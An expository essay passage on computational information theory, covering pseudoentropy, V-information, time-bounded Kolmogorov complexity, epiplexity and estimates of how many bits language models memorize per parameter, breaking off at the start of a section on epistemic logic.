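KL divergence is the extra average loss of a forecaster who announces Q when the outcomes follow P. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads has an average loss of 1.74 bits instead of 1, so the divergence is 0.74 bits. It is zero only when the distributions match, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen.

Salil Vadhan and Jia Zheng proved the theorem in 2012, and Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, restate it. Let X be an n-bit string and Y a label of O(log n) bits, so that the number of possible labels is at most polynomial in n. For any k ≥ 0, these two statements are equivalent, up to negligible terms:

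- Some Z has H(Z|X) ≥ H(Y|X) + k, and (X, Z) is indistinguishable from (X, Y).
- Every polynomial-time randomized algorithm A has D((X, Y)‖(X, A(X))) ≥ k.

The algorithm A reads X and outputs labels meant to follow the distribution of Y given X. By the theorem, the gap between how random Y looks and how random it is equals the gap between Y's distribution given X and the closest imitation an efficient algorithm can produce.

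One direction has a short proof. The loss of any efficient predictor f, log₂ 1/f[x](y), can serve as the basis of a test. The average loss is H(Y|X) + D on the real labels, where D is the predictor's divergence, and at least H(Z|X) on a look-alike Z, since no predictor can do better. The two averages must be nearly equal, because otherwise the test would distinguish Z from the real labels. So H(Z|X) is at most about H(Y|X) + D.

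Now let V contain all efficient predictors. The V-entropy, which is the lowest average loss in V, is then H(Y|X) plus the smallest divergence, and the theorem says what that divergence is:

H_V(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + min D ≈ max H(Z|X)

The maximum is over the look-alikes of Y, so the V-entropy of a short label given X is its pseudoentropy given X. Without X, an efficient predictor can have the frequencies of all the labels built in, so H_V(Y) is simply H(Y). Subtracting V-information from mutual information then gives

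I(X;Y) − I_V(X→Y) ≈ max H(Z|X) − H(Y|X)

The information that an efficient observer cannot use is exactly the extra randomness that Y appears to have.

Suppose an office sends one-bit messages, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It sends 30% of them in plain text and encrypts the rest with a secure public-key cipher. X is the transmission and the public key, and Y is the message. An unlimited observer can decrypt everything, so the mutual information is 1 bit. An efficient predictor can read the plain messages but gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the encrypted ones, so its average loss is 0.7 bits. The best look-alike Z equals Y for the plain messages and is a fresh coin toss for the encrypted ones, so its entropy given X is also 0.7 bits. The V-information is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 bits.

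In the office example, the hard cases are all encrypted messages. Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma of 1995, which Thomas Holenstein sharpened in 2005, gives a similar result for any yes-or-no question. If every efficient program gets at least a fraction δ of the cases wrong, then there is a set containing about 2δ of the cases on which no efficient program does noticeably better than guessing. In the office, δ is 35%, the best program's error rate, and the set is the encrypted messages, which make up 70% of the total.

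*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) gives an exact version, with no negligible terms, that applies to any finite set of tests and also covers weak predictors. The predictors are weighted sums of the tests, converted to probabilities as in logistic regression. Their lowest average loss, plus a penalty on large weights, equals the highest entropy of a look-alike that passes the tests within a set tolerance. In the exclusive-or example, suppose the tests use the raw bits a and b and a constant. The average of aY is ¼ whether Y is the real label or a coin toss. The coin toss passes the other tests too, which is why logistic regression on the raw bits has a loss of 1 bit. Once the tests include the product ab, the coin toss fails, because the average of abY is 0 for the real label and ⅛ for the coin toss.

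### Long labels and fixed budgets

The Vadhan–Zheng theorem fails for long labels. When Y is the input to a one-way function and X is the output, the V-entropy of Y given X is high because no efficient predictor can find the input. The pseudoentropy is nearly zero because an efficient test can check whether a proposed input produces X. This gap cannot occur with polynomially many labels, since a program that can check one label efficiently can try them all. The theorem therefore applies to a yes-or-no answer or the choice of a single token, but not to a whole paragraph of text.

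The theorem gives a suitable predictor only after we fix a maximum size T for the tests and a tolerance ε for their success, so it does not provide one predictor that is the best possible against every polynomial time limit. The predictor can also be larger than the tests by a factor of roughly ℓ/ε², where ℓ is the number of bits in the label. For a yes-or-no label and a tolerance of 1%, that factor is about 10,000, ignoring constants and some smaller terms.

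For a fixed budget T, the equality becomes a pair of bounds. The highest entropy of a look-alike that fools tests of size T is at most about the loss of the best predictor of a size somewhat smaller than T, and at least about the loss of the best predictor of a size larger than T. These bounds can be far apart. If computing Y from X takes a circuit 100 times larger than T, the loss could be 1 bit at the smaller size and 0 at the larger.

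### Why an efficient look-alike exists

Proving the harder half of the theorem requires a look-alike for Y that an efficient program can produce from X, even if Y is extremely hard to compute from X. The regularity lemma provides one. For any X and short Y, there is an efficient randomized program S for which (X, S(X)) is indistinguishable from (X, Y). Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Vadhan proved the lemma for one-bit labels in 2009, and Dimitar Jetchev and Krzysztof Pietrzak extended it to longer labels in 2014.

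The proof builds S by repeated correction, starting with a version that gives every label the same probability. If some test can distinguish S(X) from Y, the test shows how to adjust the probabilities to reduce the error, and S is updated accordingly. Each correction reduces a measure of the remaining error by at least a fixed amount, so the process ends after about ℓ/ε² corrections. The final S is efficient because it consists of that many tests and a little arithmetic.

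Jetchev and Pietrzak's version is called the leakage simulation lemma. If a device leaks a few bits related to a secret, perhaps through its power consumption, an attacker who sees X could have used S to imitate those bits convincingly, which limits how much the leak can help the attacker.

But indistinguishability alone does not guarantee that S is a good predictor. S is larger than the tests it fools, so a test may be unable to compute the probabilities S assigns and check whether they are right. If a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on certain days and it rains on 90% of them, the average loss is 0.47 bits, which is also the entropy of the forecast. If it rains on only 70% of them, the loss is 1.10 bits, but the entropy of the forecast is still 0.47 bits. The equivalence between pseudoentropy and prediction holds only if the program's entropy equals its actual loss.

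Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time, and so on for every other probability. Multicalibration, which comes from research on algorithmic fairness, is stricter. It requires that, among cases with the same forecast, no test in a given class can tell the real outcomes from random draws with the forecast probability. In fairness research, the tests might pick out groups of people, and a risk score of 20% would have to be accurate within each group.

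Sílvia Casacuberta, Cynthia Dwork and Vadhan showed in 2024 that multicalibration gives a simple proof of the theorem when the number of labels is fixed. A multicalibrated program produces the most random look-alike and is also the best efficient predictor, for Shannon entropy, min-entropy and many other measures at once. But the program has to divide the inputs into groups with similar forecasts, and the bound on the number of groups is about (1/ε)ᴸ⁻¹ for L labels and a tolerance of ε. With a tolerance of 1%, the bound is about 100 groups for 2 labels and 10¹⁴ for 8.

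Hu and Vadhan found that a weaker condition is enough. They give each test the forecast along with the input and the label, and require only that the test still cannot distinguish Y from S(X). The correction procedure works as before, and the size of the program grows polynomially with the number of labels instead of exponentially. One program still works for both Shannon entropy and min-entropy. They also proved that multicalibration cannot avoid the exponential growth in general, even with only one very simple test.

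### Decoders nobody has found

Like V-information, all of these measures take account of programs that nobody has written. One working decoder proves that a label's V-entropy is low, but proving that it is high requires ruling out every efficient program. Håstad and colleagues showed how to turn an efficiently generated distribution into a pseudorandom generator if its pseudoentropy is sufficiently larger than its entropy. Proving such a gap for even one of these distributions would therefore prove that one-way functions exist.

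In practice, people infer that no decoder exists from their failure to find one. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review when an AI model found a faster attack in 60 hours. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack still takes exponential time but reduces the expected work of recovering the smallest key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. It would have worked throughout those two years, so the reviewers' failure to find it was weak evidence that the keys were strong.

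Hu and Vadhan also prove a version of their result that constructs the predictor from samples of X and Y. The construction needs a subroutine that can find a distinguishing test whenever the current predictor fails one. An analyst who has this subroutine can efficiently find a nearly optimal decoder; otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that the decoder exists.

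## How much information does one string hold when computing time is limited?

V-information and pseudoentropy describe probability distributions, but a trained network's weights are a single fixed string of numbers, which has an entropy of zero whatever it contains. An analyst could treat the weights as random by imagining many training runs on different data. However, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that in practice there is one dataset and one trained model, and nobody can estimate an entropy from a single sample.

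Entropy also depends more on the alternatives to a message than on the message itself. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is as long and irregular as an encyclopedia. In 1965 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which requires no list of alternatives and no probabilities.

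### Program length and running time

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, in effect a fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

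Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. The constant is the same for every string, but it can be thousands of bits, so K means little for short strings.

K ignores running time, and no algorithm can compute it for every string. Kolmogorov suggested a time limit in the same paper, as Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) note in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*. The time-bounded complexity is

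K^t(x) = min { |p| : p outputs x within t steps }

where |p| is the length of p. In theorems, t is usually a function of the string's length, such as n². A longer deadline can only lower K^t, and K^t never falls below K. Changing the language now affects the deadline too. For the machines that Lu and Oliveira (2022) use in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, t steps on another machine become at most a constant times t log t.

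Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no fixed deadline and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : p outputs x within t steps }

A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps gives a total of 140. This sum bounds the time needed to search for a solution. Suppose a puzzle's solution is easy to check and has a Kt of k for programs that can read the puzzle. Anyone can then find a solution by running every program of each length i up to k for 2ᵏ⁻ⁱ steps and checking the outputs. The search takes roughly 2ᵏ steps for each length.

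Attackers in cryptography can toss coins, so researchers also use a probabilistic version of K^t, called pK^t. For a string x, it is the smallest k such that, for at least two-thirds of random strings w, some k-bit program turns w into x within t steps. Lu and Oliveira describe w as a public random string that a sender and a receiver share. Most strings remain incompressible even with access to w. Several theorems hold for pK^t without the unproved assumptions they need for K^t.

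All these measures have conditional forms. K^t(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y within t steps when it receives x as input. The information that x holds about y, at deadline t, is then

K^t(y) − K^t(y|x)

This is the time-bounded version of K(y) − K(y|x), which *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the information x contains about y. The time limit restricts which decoders are allowed, as V does in V-information, but here a decoder's length also counts toward the description length.

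### Computational depth

The difference K^t(x) − K(x) is the computational depth of x. A string of a million zeros has almost no depth because its short program is also fast, and a typical random string has almost none because its K is already close to its length. A deep string has a short program, but all its short programs are slow. A table of the correct result for every chess position with seven pieces is probably deep. A short program can compute it from the rules, but a program with barely enough time to print the table presumably has to contain most of it.

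In *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, Ball and Guan (2026) use deep strings to check that a company has set aside disk space. A verifier sends a short random seed, and the company spends a long time T expanding it into a large file. Later the verifier asks for the bits at random positions and allows only a short time t for the reply. If no description much shorter than the file can produce it that quickly, a company that has deleted the file cannot answer reliably. The relevant depth is K^t − K^T, with both deadlines finite. Ball and Guan note that the scheme doesn't strictly need the file to be deep, because a short, fast description would do no harm if nobody could find it.

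### Symmetry of information

Without time limits, Kolmogorov complexity has a chain rule like Shannon's. For n-bit strings x and y,

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x) = K(y) + K(x|y)

up to an error of order log n. It follows that x holds about as much information about y as y holds about x.

The hard part of the proof is showing that describing the strings one after the other takes almost as few bits as describing them together. Let k = K(x,y), and list every string y′ for which K(x,y′) is at most k. If the list has about 2ᵐ entries, y's position in it takes about m bits to specify, so K(y|x) is at most about m. Fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ pairs have complexity k or less, so at most about 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ strings have lists as long as x's. Specifying x's position among those strings takes about k − m bits. The two positions together take about k bits, but making the lists requires running every program of up to k bits.

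A time-limited reader can't finish that search, and one-way functions break the symmetry, as they do for V-information. Let f map each 256-bit string to a different 256-bit string, and suppose the programming language has a fast built-in command for f. Pick x at random and let y = f(x). With a deadline of 2³⁰ steps, x gives nearly all 256 bits of y, because a tiny program can compute y by applying f to x.

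In the other direction, suppose no attack of about 2¹⁰⁰ steps has a noticeable chance of recovering x from y. Then K^t(x|y) is at least about 70 bits for nearly every x, because otherwise an attacker could run every program shorter than 70 bits on y for 2³⁰ steps each and use f to check the outputs. So y gives at most about 186 bits of information about x.

Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas proved in 1993 that one-way functions rule out time-bounded symmetry, and asked whether the converse holds. Hirahara and colleagues proved a version of the converse for pK^t, showing that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces pairs of strings for which symmetry fails noticeably often. If one-way functions don't exist, pK^t with a polynomial deadline is close to K for most strings from any efficient source, according to *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its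 Applications* (2024). An efficient source would then almost never produce a deep string, at least if depth is defined with pK^t instead of K^t.

The symmetry still holds when memory is limited instead of time, as Bauwens and Marchenko (2025) explain in *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive*. A search through all the programs takes a very long time, but it can reuse the same memory for each one. Goldberg and colleagues found that symmetry also holds on average for randomized versions of Kt in which the programs may guess. Given f(x), a short program can describe x by guessing it and checking the guess with f, but this doesn't give us a way to find x.

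### The difficulty of computing K^t

Trying every program no longer than x gives K^t(x) for any string x, but takes exponential time. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that whether a much faster method exists depends on cryptography. For any polynomial deadline t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n steps, with ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This means that, for some polynomial p, no efficient randomized algorithm computes K^t correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

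The word "mildly" is needed because rough estimates are easy. Most strings are incompressible, so an algorithm that always answers n is nearly right for most of them, but recognizing the compressible ones is hard.

Liu and Pass construct a one-way function from the hardness of K^t. Their function reads a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ with the result. Someone who could invert this function could look for a program of 1 bit that outputs x, then 2 bits, and so on. The first success would reveal both K^t(x) and a shortest program, so finding the program is on average no harder than computing its length.

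For the other direction, Liu and Pass start from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have low K^t, since the seed and the generator's code describe them, while random strings almost always have high K^t. An algorithm that computes K^t could therefore tell the two apart. But an algorithm that is right only for most strings might fail on the generator's outputs, which are usually a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass solve this problem with a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and loses very little entropy. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with few errors must get many of them right.

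Secure encryption needs problems that are hard on typical inputs, but many hardness results concern only the worst inputs. The polynomial hierarchy is a class of problems that includes every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is not known whether all problems in the hierarchy must be easy in the worst case if they are all easy on average. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this question is equivalent to one about two ways of estimating pK^t, where the programs may also use a solver for a problem in the hierarchy.

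In the coarse version, an algorithm must distinguish strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that have no similarly short program even under a polynomially larger limit, such as t² steps. In the fine version, the larger limit is only t plus a polynomial in n. The hierarchy is easy on average exactly when the coarse version is easy, and easy in the worst case exactly when the fine version is easy. So the open question is whether an efficient algorithm for the coarse version would give one for the fine version.

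Depth explains the first of these equivalences. Goldberg and colleagues show that an algorithm for the coarse version can be used to solve problems in the hierarchy on an input x in roughly 2ᵈ steps, where d is a form of x's depth. Most inputs have a depth of order log n and so take polynomial time, which means only the rare deep inputs can be hard. They also proved that the open question can't be settled by any argument that would still hold if every program had access to the same extra source of answers. Many standard proofs in complexity theory are of this kind.

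None of these results proves that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP. But VP ≠ VNP concerns formulas built from additions and multiplications, and doesn't imply that one-way functions exist.

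### Describing and discovering

K^t limits the time for running a program but not for finding it. This makes a large difference for the generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits. If the generator program is 300 bits long, the output's K^t is at most about 428, although its pseudoentropy is about 1,000. Lu and Oliveira illustrate a randomized version of K^t with a sender who has unlimited computing power and a receiver who has only t steps. The sender finds the shortest usable description, and the receiver runs it. Pseudoentropy is the better measure for an observer who receives only the string.

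*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) stresses the same distinction between whether a short description exists and whether anyone can find it efficiently. So, as with V-entropy, a failed search does not show that K^t is high.

Local search may not help either. Myrisiotis (2026), in *Reconfiguration of Time-Bounded Descriptions*, took all programs of a given length that output a given string by a deadline, and linked any two that differ in one bit. For almost all strings of m bits, the programs of 2m + 3 bits form exponentially many separate groups once the deadline is long enough. A search that changes one bit at a time cannot move between groups without passing through programs that fail to output the string in time.

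### A network that stores 20,000 bits

Suppose a company gives each of 1,000 employees a random 20-bit code and trains a network on the list. Let θ be the network's weights, and let y be all the codes in order, 20,000 bits long. Because the codes are random, K^t(y) is almost certainly very close to 20,000, whatever the time limit. Suppose an analyst then writes a fast 5,000-bit program that reads θ, runs the network on each employee's number and outputs every code correctly. Then K^t(y|θ) is at most 5,000, so θ supplied at least about 15,000 bits. A shorter program would raise this lower bound.

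Writing all the codes into the program would make it about 20,000 bits long and leave θ with no credit. If the network had stored only 500 of the codes, the program would have to include the remaining codes, which take up 10,000 bits, and the credit would fall to 5,000 bits.

The analyst may even choose the program after seeing the codes. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 5,000 bits, and if θ were unrelated to the codes, the chance that any of these programs would turn θ into y would be below 2⁻¹⁴⁹⁹⁹. But the analyst must fix the programming language before the company draws the codes, or the answers could be hidden in the language. V-information lacks this safeguard, since a family V can include a predictor with the answers built in without penalty.

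Counting length can also penalize a legitimate decoder. A probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits to write out in full, over three times the length of all the codes combined. Unless its weights have a much shorter description, the probe would have to recover far more facts before θ got any credit.

A network can supply information even if its outputs are usually wrong. Suppose it gives each correct code a probability of 1/32, compared with about one in a million for a blind guess. Codes sampled from the network's probabilities would be wrong 97% of the time, but a method called arithmetic coding can use those probabilities to specify each correct code in about 5 bits. The corrections then take 5,000 bits, plus a fixed decoding routine, and θ still supplies nearly 15,000 bits.

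Morris and colleagues used this connection between probabilities and code lengths to measure how much language models can store. They trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, and increased the amount of data until the number of memorized bits stopped rising. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, storing 15,000 bits would take around 4,200 parameters.

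Ordinary facts are harder to measure because they are not random. Nobody knows K^t(y) for a list of capital cities, and compression gives only upper bounds on K^t(y) and K^t(y|θ), so it can't determine the difference between them. For real text, Morris and colleagues counted only the bits that the model saved beyond those saved by a larger model trained on much more data. The result therefore depends on which larger model is used.

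When a program can calculate the facts stored in θ, the number of bits credited to θ depends on the deadline. If θ stored the chess table, it would supply many bits at a short deadline and almost none at a deadline long enough to calculate the table from the rules. The difference between these two amounts is roughly the table's depth between those deadlines.

Penalizing a decoder for its length does not rule out a decoder with a secret key written into it, like the one in the RSA example. Suppose the weights held the codes only in encrypted form, and the 128-bit key had been lost. Including the key would make the decoder only 128 bits longer, so by this measure θ would still supply most of the 20,000 bits.

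## How can learnable structure be told apart from noise?

The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes. DeepMind's AlphaZero, published in 2018, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It became better than any human player, using a neural network with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in that network came from. The training algorithm is also short, so a short program containing the rules, the algorithm and a random seed would output the trained weights if it ran for long enough. The Kolmogorov complexity K of the weights is therefore small. Their K^t for a short deadline is presumably large, but a random list of the same size also has a large K^t, so neither measure distinguishes skill from noise.

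### Two-part codes

A two-part code first describes a model and then uses the model to describe the data. If it takes L(H) bits to write down a model H, and H gives the data x a probability of P(x|H), the total length is

L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H)

Statisticians who follow the minimum description length principle choose the model that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data using it. Suppose the data are a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 might take 100 bits to write down, and the tosses then take about 469,000 bits instead of a million. The 100 bits describe the structure in the data, and the 469,000 bits describe the noise.

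In 1988 Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication, a measure of the structure in a single string. In its simplest version, the sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which x is a typical member. A member is typical if, given the set, no description of it is much shorter than its position in the set. A random string is typical of the set of all strings of its length, and a string of a million zeros is typical of the set that contains only that string. Both sets have short descriptions, so both strings have low sophistication.

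But sophistication puts no limit on running time, and with unlimited time a short program can produce most apparent structure. For example, one can play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, so perfect play has very little sophistication. High-sophistication strings exist, but Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem implies that no formal system can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

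Replacing K with K^t in the definition of sophistication doesn't work either. The standard definition requires the model to be a program that halts on every input. This rules out a general interpreter, which could otherwise serve as a tiny model for every string, with all the content in the second part of the code. Under a time limit, an interpreter with a built-in timer always halts. Finzi and colleagues show that it can then serve as the model for every string, so every string has almost no sophistication.

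### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues instead limit the running time of the model itself. Let X be a random dataset of n bits. They consider programs that can, within T(n) steps, generate a sample dataset and also calculate the probability of any given dataset. Let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over X. The epiplexity of X is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with it:

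S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Suppose a 100-bit program needs 1 bit per symbol to describe some data, and a 50,000-bit program needs 0.9. For 100,000 symbols, the program and the encoded data total 100,100 bits with the shorter program and 140,000 with the longer one. The shorter program gives the smaller total, so the epiplexity is its length, 100 bits. For a million symbols, the totals are 1,000,100 and 950,000 bits, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. Larger datasets usually have more epiplexity because they justify a more detailed model. If the longer program took more than T steps, the epiplexity would stay at 100 bits.

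A pseudorandom generator's output has almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the output has n bits and no efficient test can distinguish it from coin tosses with an advantage above ε, then for any polynomial time limit, H_T is at least n − 2 − nε and S_T is at most a constant plus nε. A program can assign a probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾ or more to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings, so a random n-bit string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the program is efficient, an efficient test can check whether a string is one of them, so the generator's output is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Any efficient program therefore needs almost n bits on average to describe the output. Since a very short program for coin tosses already achieves a total of about n bits, P* can't be much longer than that program.

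The theorem treats the seed as random. If X is one fixed output of the generator that stretches 128 bits to 1,000, a program with the seed written into it describes X in about 428 bits, and most of those bits count as epiplexity. A real dataset is also a single string, so its epiplexity depends on the distribution an analyst assumes it came from. In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, and this training would not recover the seed.

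Proving that a dataset has high epiplexity is much harder. If one-way functions exist, some distributions have epiplexity at least proportional to log n, but for a trillion bits log₂ n is only about 40. The proof uses data generated with a hidden key. Each short program can predict the data well for only a negligible fraction of the keys, so if there are few enough programs, all of them must fail for some key. This limits the argument to programs of logarithmic length. The true epiplexity may be far higher than this bound.

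Epiplexity explains the AlphaZero puzzle by taking into account the learner's limited computing time. A player who can't search the whole game needs to know many patterns to play well, even though the rules are short. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can fall sharply if the learner receives the simulator's code. But the code helps only a learner with enough time to use it.

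Finzi and colleagues observed such a collapse when they trained transformers to predict a row of cells after 64 steps of a simple rule. Some models predicted the final row directly, and others first predicted intermediate rows. As the computing budget grew, the direct models improved and epiplexity rose, probably because these models were learning how moving patterns in the rows interact. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models gave the shorter total description. Epiplexity then fell abruptly, probably because the step-by-step models had learned the rule and were applying it repeatedly.

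### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search all programs for P*, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They describe the training run rather than writing out every weight, because the weights would greatly overstate the information in a large network trained on little data.

In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's probabilities, both train their networks on it, and they repeat this with each following batch. The loss is the code length per token, so the length of the whole message is the area under the training loss curve. The message gives the receiver both the data and the trained network. To estimate how much of its length is due to the network, Finzi and colleagues subtract the code length of the same data under the final network, which leaves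 the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

If the loss averages 4.5 bits per token over a billion tokens and ends at 4 bits, the area between the loss curve and the final loss gives an estimate of 500 million bits of learnable structure. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost immediately.

The subtraction relies on symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that the result isn't a valid code, because it gives no way to rebuild the network from that many bits. Slow learning also enlarges the area, so a badly chosen learning rate could look like extra structure. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the training settings that give the shortest total description.

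The stricter method, requential coding, uses two networks. A teacher trains on real data, while a student generates candidate texts from a shared stream of pseudorandom numbers. At each step, the sender uses the teacher's probabilities to select one candidate for the student to train on, so that the selected texts follow the teacher's distribution. A receiver with the same student and random numbers can generate the same candidates, so the sender transmits only the selected candidate's index. This takes about D(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution and P is the student's. For example, if the teacher's distribution is the student's restricted to texts that the student generates one-eighth of the time, the sender needs about eight candidates to find a suitable one, and its index takes about 3 bits.

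Adding these lengths gives the length of a real code for the student. Researchers calculate it without sending anything, because finding suitable candidates would take far too long. In Finzi and colleagues' experiments, the area estimate was usually several times larger than the teacher–student estimate, but both ranked the datasets similarly. The stricter teacher–student code describes only the student, which approximates the teacher. It also never gets shorter when the student forgets something, so it can overstate what the student retains.

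### Chess games in two orders

To test whether the order of data matters, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on games from Lichess, a chess website. One version of each game listed the moves and then the final board, and the other put the board first. The moves determine the final board, so it is straightforward to calculate, but predicting the moves from the board requires working backwards. The models had 1 million to 160 million parameters and trained on about 5 billion characters.

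The board-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although the difference disappeared at small computing budgets. Finzi and colleagues then took a 10-million-parameter model trained on each order and fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The models were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first model was better at sorting positions into nine categories according to which side was ahead and by how much.

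Finzi and colleagues suggest that working backwards forced the model to develop a richer representation of the board. But the examples in the sorting task also started with the board, so the model may have benefited from a familiar format. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on a new task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

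### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using 5 billion tokens of each, where a token was one character or one pixel. They used the teacher–student method with models of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

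For larger datasets, they used published formulas for how a network's loss falls with more parameters and data. With a very large computing budget, the area estimate for D tokens approaches

S = β/(1−β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where D₀ and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the data grows. With their constants, a trillion tokens of text have about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, and a trillion tokens of 32 × 32 images have about 5 billion. These are about 3% and 0.15% of the total information. Converting images into tokens that stand for larger visual features, instead of single pixels, raises the image figure to about 14 billion bits. The comparison therefore depends partly on how researchers encode the images.

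Qiu and colleagues used an improved teacher–student code and also found more learnable structure in text than in images. Text and images both had more than random or repeating strings. They trained on each dataset only once, because a network trained repeatedly on random data can memorize it.

### Bits per parameter

Other researchers use that memorization to measure how much a network can store. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes that this figure came from synthetic facts. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), the models in that study stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

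Morris and colleagues instead based their estimate of about 3.6 bits on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so encoding it without a model took 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how much a model had stored by how many of those bits it saved. Even after a million training steps, a model may not have found the best way to store the data, so the true capacity could be higher.

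More recent estimates vary with the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in a family of small transformers trained on random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.00 bits per parameter in adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a trained model, when the model had 1.5 billion parameters. On a smaller model, training an adapter on the largest dataset reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840. This was still above the 704-bit baseline, so the estimate of memorized information was zero, although the adapter had learned the overall statistics of the tokens.

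Ordinary training uses much less of this capacity. Qiu and colleagues trained language models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of compute. The students' codes came to about 1 bit per parameter, and fewer as the models grew. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss as smaller ones. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has absorbed.

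With real text, a model can also save space by learning patterns that many examples share. Morris and colleagues found that their models first filled their capacity by memorizing individual texts. As the datasets grew beyond that point, the models memorized less about individual texts and became better at predicting new ones.

None of these totals shows which facts a model knows. Suppose someone swapped the names "Canberra" and "Ottawa" everywhere in the training text. A short program could undo the swap, so the amount of structure in the data would barely change, and a network trained on the altered text would absorb about as many bits as before. But the network would learn the wrong capital for both Australia and Canada.

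## What is it to know only what one can compute?

Counting bits does not distinguish a network that learned the right capitals from one that learned the wrong ones. Logicians ask when an agent knows a given fact. The agent can be a person, a program or any machine that takes in information. The usual definition, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962, treats every agent as a perfect reasoner. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers have looked for definitions that suit agents who must compute what they know.

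### Possible worlds

A dealer gives Ann, Bob and Carol one card each from three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. There are six possible deals. Ann looks at her card and sees the 2, which leaves two deals: either Bob has the 1 and Carol the 3, or the other way round. Bob's card is odd in both, so Ann knows that it is odd. She doesn't know that it is the 1, because in one of the two deals it is the 3.

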